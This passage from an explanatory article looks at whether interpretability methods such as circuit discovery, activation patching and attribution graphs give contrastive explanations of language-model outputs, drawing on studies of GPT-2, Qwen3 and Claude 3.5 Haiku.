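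Newer research mostly concerns programs that search for circuits automatically, and some of it is reassuring. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four ways of altering the input to ESM-3, a model of protein sequences. The choice of alteration affected the circuit's size more than the mechanism it revealed. *Query Circuits* (2025) compares circuits for a Mary and John prompt and five paraphrases of it. The circuits differed but shared a core, and 30% to 50% of the connections in single-prompt circuits also belonged to the circuit for the task as a whole.

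In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) got different circuits even when they repeated a search on the same kind of prompt. They extracted 75 circuits from five small models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence of either common or rare tokens. Although they differed, the circuits were interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of a circuit's performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models trained to follow two rules using separate parts. Makou and colleagues conclude that a search picks one of many equally valid circuits, so a single result doesn't identify the mechanism.

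The scores that researchers use to compare circuits can also be misleading. Makou and colleagues found that a circuit's accuracy could appear up to 85 percentage points higher if the test kept all the outgoing connections of the selected parts instead of only the selected connections. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms* (2026) reports that faithfulness scores can favour the worse of two circuits, even if the same method found both and they are the same size. How often this happens depends on how the evaluators intervene on the model.

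A patching result applies only to the foil, the kind of altered prompt and the measure used. The general claim that GPT-2 avoids the repeated name is better supported than any particular list of the attention heads responsible.

Comparison with a second case is useful even without patching. Chen and colleagues traced contributions to the correct name through GPT-2 Small and found that parts of the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt. They then compared these prompts with ones that had three unrelated names. In the layers just after the first two, heads from the known circuit appeared among the traced sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the prompts with unrelated names, while other parts dropped by at most 19 points. The first layer's credit hardly changed, so it seems to act like a constant. Chen and colleagues also note that not every prompt has a suitable altered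 version.

### Tracing mistakes on realistic tasks

In their study of Qwen3 models, Tan and colleagues contrasted only the outputs, because a chatbot's mistakes rarely come with a matching prompt that differs in one word. They used AttnLRP to pass the logit difference between the wrong token and a correct one back through every layer, and recorded how much of it passed through each hidden state. This produced an attribution graph in which each node is the hidden state of one token at one layer.

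| Benchmark | Task | Model size (parameters) | Failures | Usable token pairs | Average input in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.6 billion | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks for agents | 4 billion | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 0.6 billion | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Coding | 0.6 billion | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

Tan and colleagues had four other language models identify the first wrong token, and had people check the cases where at least two picked the same one. They then looked for a foil among the failing model's ten most likely tokens at that point and, if necessary, among those of a larger model. If neither list contained a suitable token, they chose one themselves.

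The foil had to lead the model back to a correct answer, and this recovery test excluded the most failures. The researchers found no suitable foil for 67% of instruction-following failures and 68% of failures on agent tasks. In coding, the more common obstacle was identifying the first wrong token, which they couldn't do for 43% of failures.

The counts in the paper don't agree. The percentages in the table imply about 55 usable cases for instructions, 37 for mathematics and 53 for coding, but an appendix presented as complete lists 21, 17 and 19. Either way, the findings come from a minority of the failures, and failures with one clear turning point are probably overrepresented.

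Two annotators judged whether each mistake was visible in a map of the input tokens, only in the attribution graph, or in neither. Outside mathematics, the map showed most of the mistakes. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word, as with the instruction not to use commas.

Giving too much weight to an irrelevant token was also common, especially in coding and agent tasks. In one coding problem, a function had to list the even digits between two numbers given in either order. The loop should have started from the smaller number, but the 0.6-billion-parameter model started it from the first number, a. The map showed that the model had relied heavily on the "(a" in the function's definition. An 8-billion-parameter model relied on it much less.

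In another case, the user asked for names for a new tonic, written in double angle brackets, and told the model to repeat the request before answering. After repeating it, the model should have written "<<" but wrote "First", whose logit was 5.25 higher. The input map didn't explain the error, because the words about brackets did count against "First".

In the attribution graph, the "<<" in the prompt overtook "First" at layer 16, where its score jumped from 6.72 to 14.0. "First" then gained at layers 18, 20 and 23, "<<" gained at layers 22 and 24, and "First" ended up ahead. The graph shows where the output shifted to "First", but not what those later layers were computing. In the prompt, "First" comes right after the request, so the model may just have continued copying.

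Many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained even with the graph. In one, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. Nothing in the prompt obviously explains the 0, and Tan and colleagues think an explanation may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

Interpreting the maps and graphs also takes a lot of judgement. On the coding benchmark, the annotators at first agreed on whether the mistake was visible in only 47% of cases. After they discussed the categories, agreement rose to 88%. Initial agreement was 71% for instructions and 50% for mathematics, but Tan and colleagues give no later figures for those benchmarks.

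They tested the maps by masking the highest-ranked input tokens in 60 failures. On average, they had to mask 1.7 tokens to stop the model from choosing the wrong token, compared with 3.7 when they ranked the tokens by a plain gradient. This is good evidence that the maps highlighted tokens that mattered to the mistake. It is weaker evidence about the contrast, because they counted any output other than the wrong token as a success, not only the foil.

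Tan and colleagues also tried other token pairs for 12 of the failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that contributed most stayed the same. They take this as a sign that the explanations are stable, but it could also mean that much of each map explains the wrong token regardless of the foil.

Tan and colleagues then tested larger models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the prompts where the smallest model had failed to follow instructions. The larger models got most of them right. In the smallest model, the instruction (such as a ban on commas) did not count against the wrong token overall. In the larger models it did, except in the cases they still got wrong, where the scores were about the same at every model size. The researchers conclude that the larger models improved for the right reasons.

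Part of this result is nearly guaranteed, because the scores roughly add up to the logit difference. Once a model gives the right token the higher logit, the total has to fall. But the method doesn't determine which part of the prompt the fall comes from, so the change in the instruction's score is evidence that the instruction influenced the larger models more.

### Attribution graphs built from learned features

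The nodes in Tan and colleagues' graphs are whole hidden states, which combine many kinds of information. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic built graphs from smaller units called features, many of which correspond to concepts people can name. To get these features, they trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, this network has up to 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active at each token.

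When the second network replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time. To explain the model's output on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, so the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a constant.

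In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that favour the first letter of each word, then to a feature for saying "DAG", and finally to the logit of "DAG".

This explains why the model wrote "DAG", but doesn't contrast it with anything. The graph ends at the logits of individual tokens. By default, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a public library for making such graphs, starts from the most likely tokens. It adds tokens until it has ten or they cover 95% of the probability, so it leaves out an unlikely foil.

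Users can change this with custom targets, which can be "specific logits or directions" according to the documentation for version 0.5.0. A logit difference corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, so the library accepts a contrastive target, but only from Python code. The documented command-line options include no such setting.

If an ordinary graph includes both the fact and the foil, a user can also calculate a feature's direct effect on the logit difference. Because the effects are linear, this is the feature's direct effect on the fact's logit minus its direct effect on the foil's. A fever feature that added 2 to the logits for both flu and pneumonia would have no direct effect on the difference. But by default, the software first prunes the graph, keeping the features with the most influence on the logits it started from. It could therefore keep the fever feature and discard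 a weaker one that separates the two illnesses. Starting from the logit difference avoids this problem.

Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph shows what information a head moved from a token, but not why the head attended to that token. In the Mary and John example, the copying heads output "Mary" because they attend to "Mary" rather than "John", so the graph would leave out most of the answer. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of research articles, adds a way to break down attention as well.

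### An explanation or a measuring device

These methods are arguably the internal counterpart of contrastive explanation. With a well-matched altered prompt, activation patching satisfies Lipton's condition better than most single-input methods, because the foil has its own causal history and patching shows which differences between the two histories affected the choice.

The opposing view is that researchers use contrast mainly to get a clean measurement. They subtract John's logit to cancel out the effect of parts that favour names in general, not to explain why the model chose Mary over John. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends a measure that is roughly linear in the logits, "such as logit difference or logprob". The log-probability of "Mary" has no foil, so a contrast is optional for this purpose.

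The results also aren't in a form that answers a person's question. Miller's review found that people expect one or two causes, chosen to suit what they already know, but activation patching gives a score for every head. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs can have millions of connections, and often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections after pruning. Pruning keeps whatever has the largest effect, which may be something the listener already knows. Researchers then group and label the features by hand. Similarly, Wang and colleagues studied what the heads attended to and tested what they copied to work out that the heads avoid a repeated name.

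Both views seem right, but they apply to different stages of the work. The experiment answers a contrastive question about the network, and a person still has to select the relevant part of the answer and put it into words.

Changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" makes GPT-2 write "John" rather than "Mary". This could mean either that the model originally chose "Mary" because John is the one giving the drink, or that it avoids the repeated name. The circuit supports the second explanation.

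The two explanations lead to different predictions when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tried prompts with an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 gave a higher probability to the wrong name, "John", in 23% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have devised these prompts without knowing the circuit, but a user who believed that the model tracked who gave the drink would have had no reason to expect the mistake.
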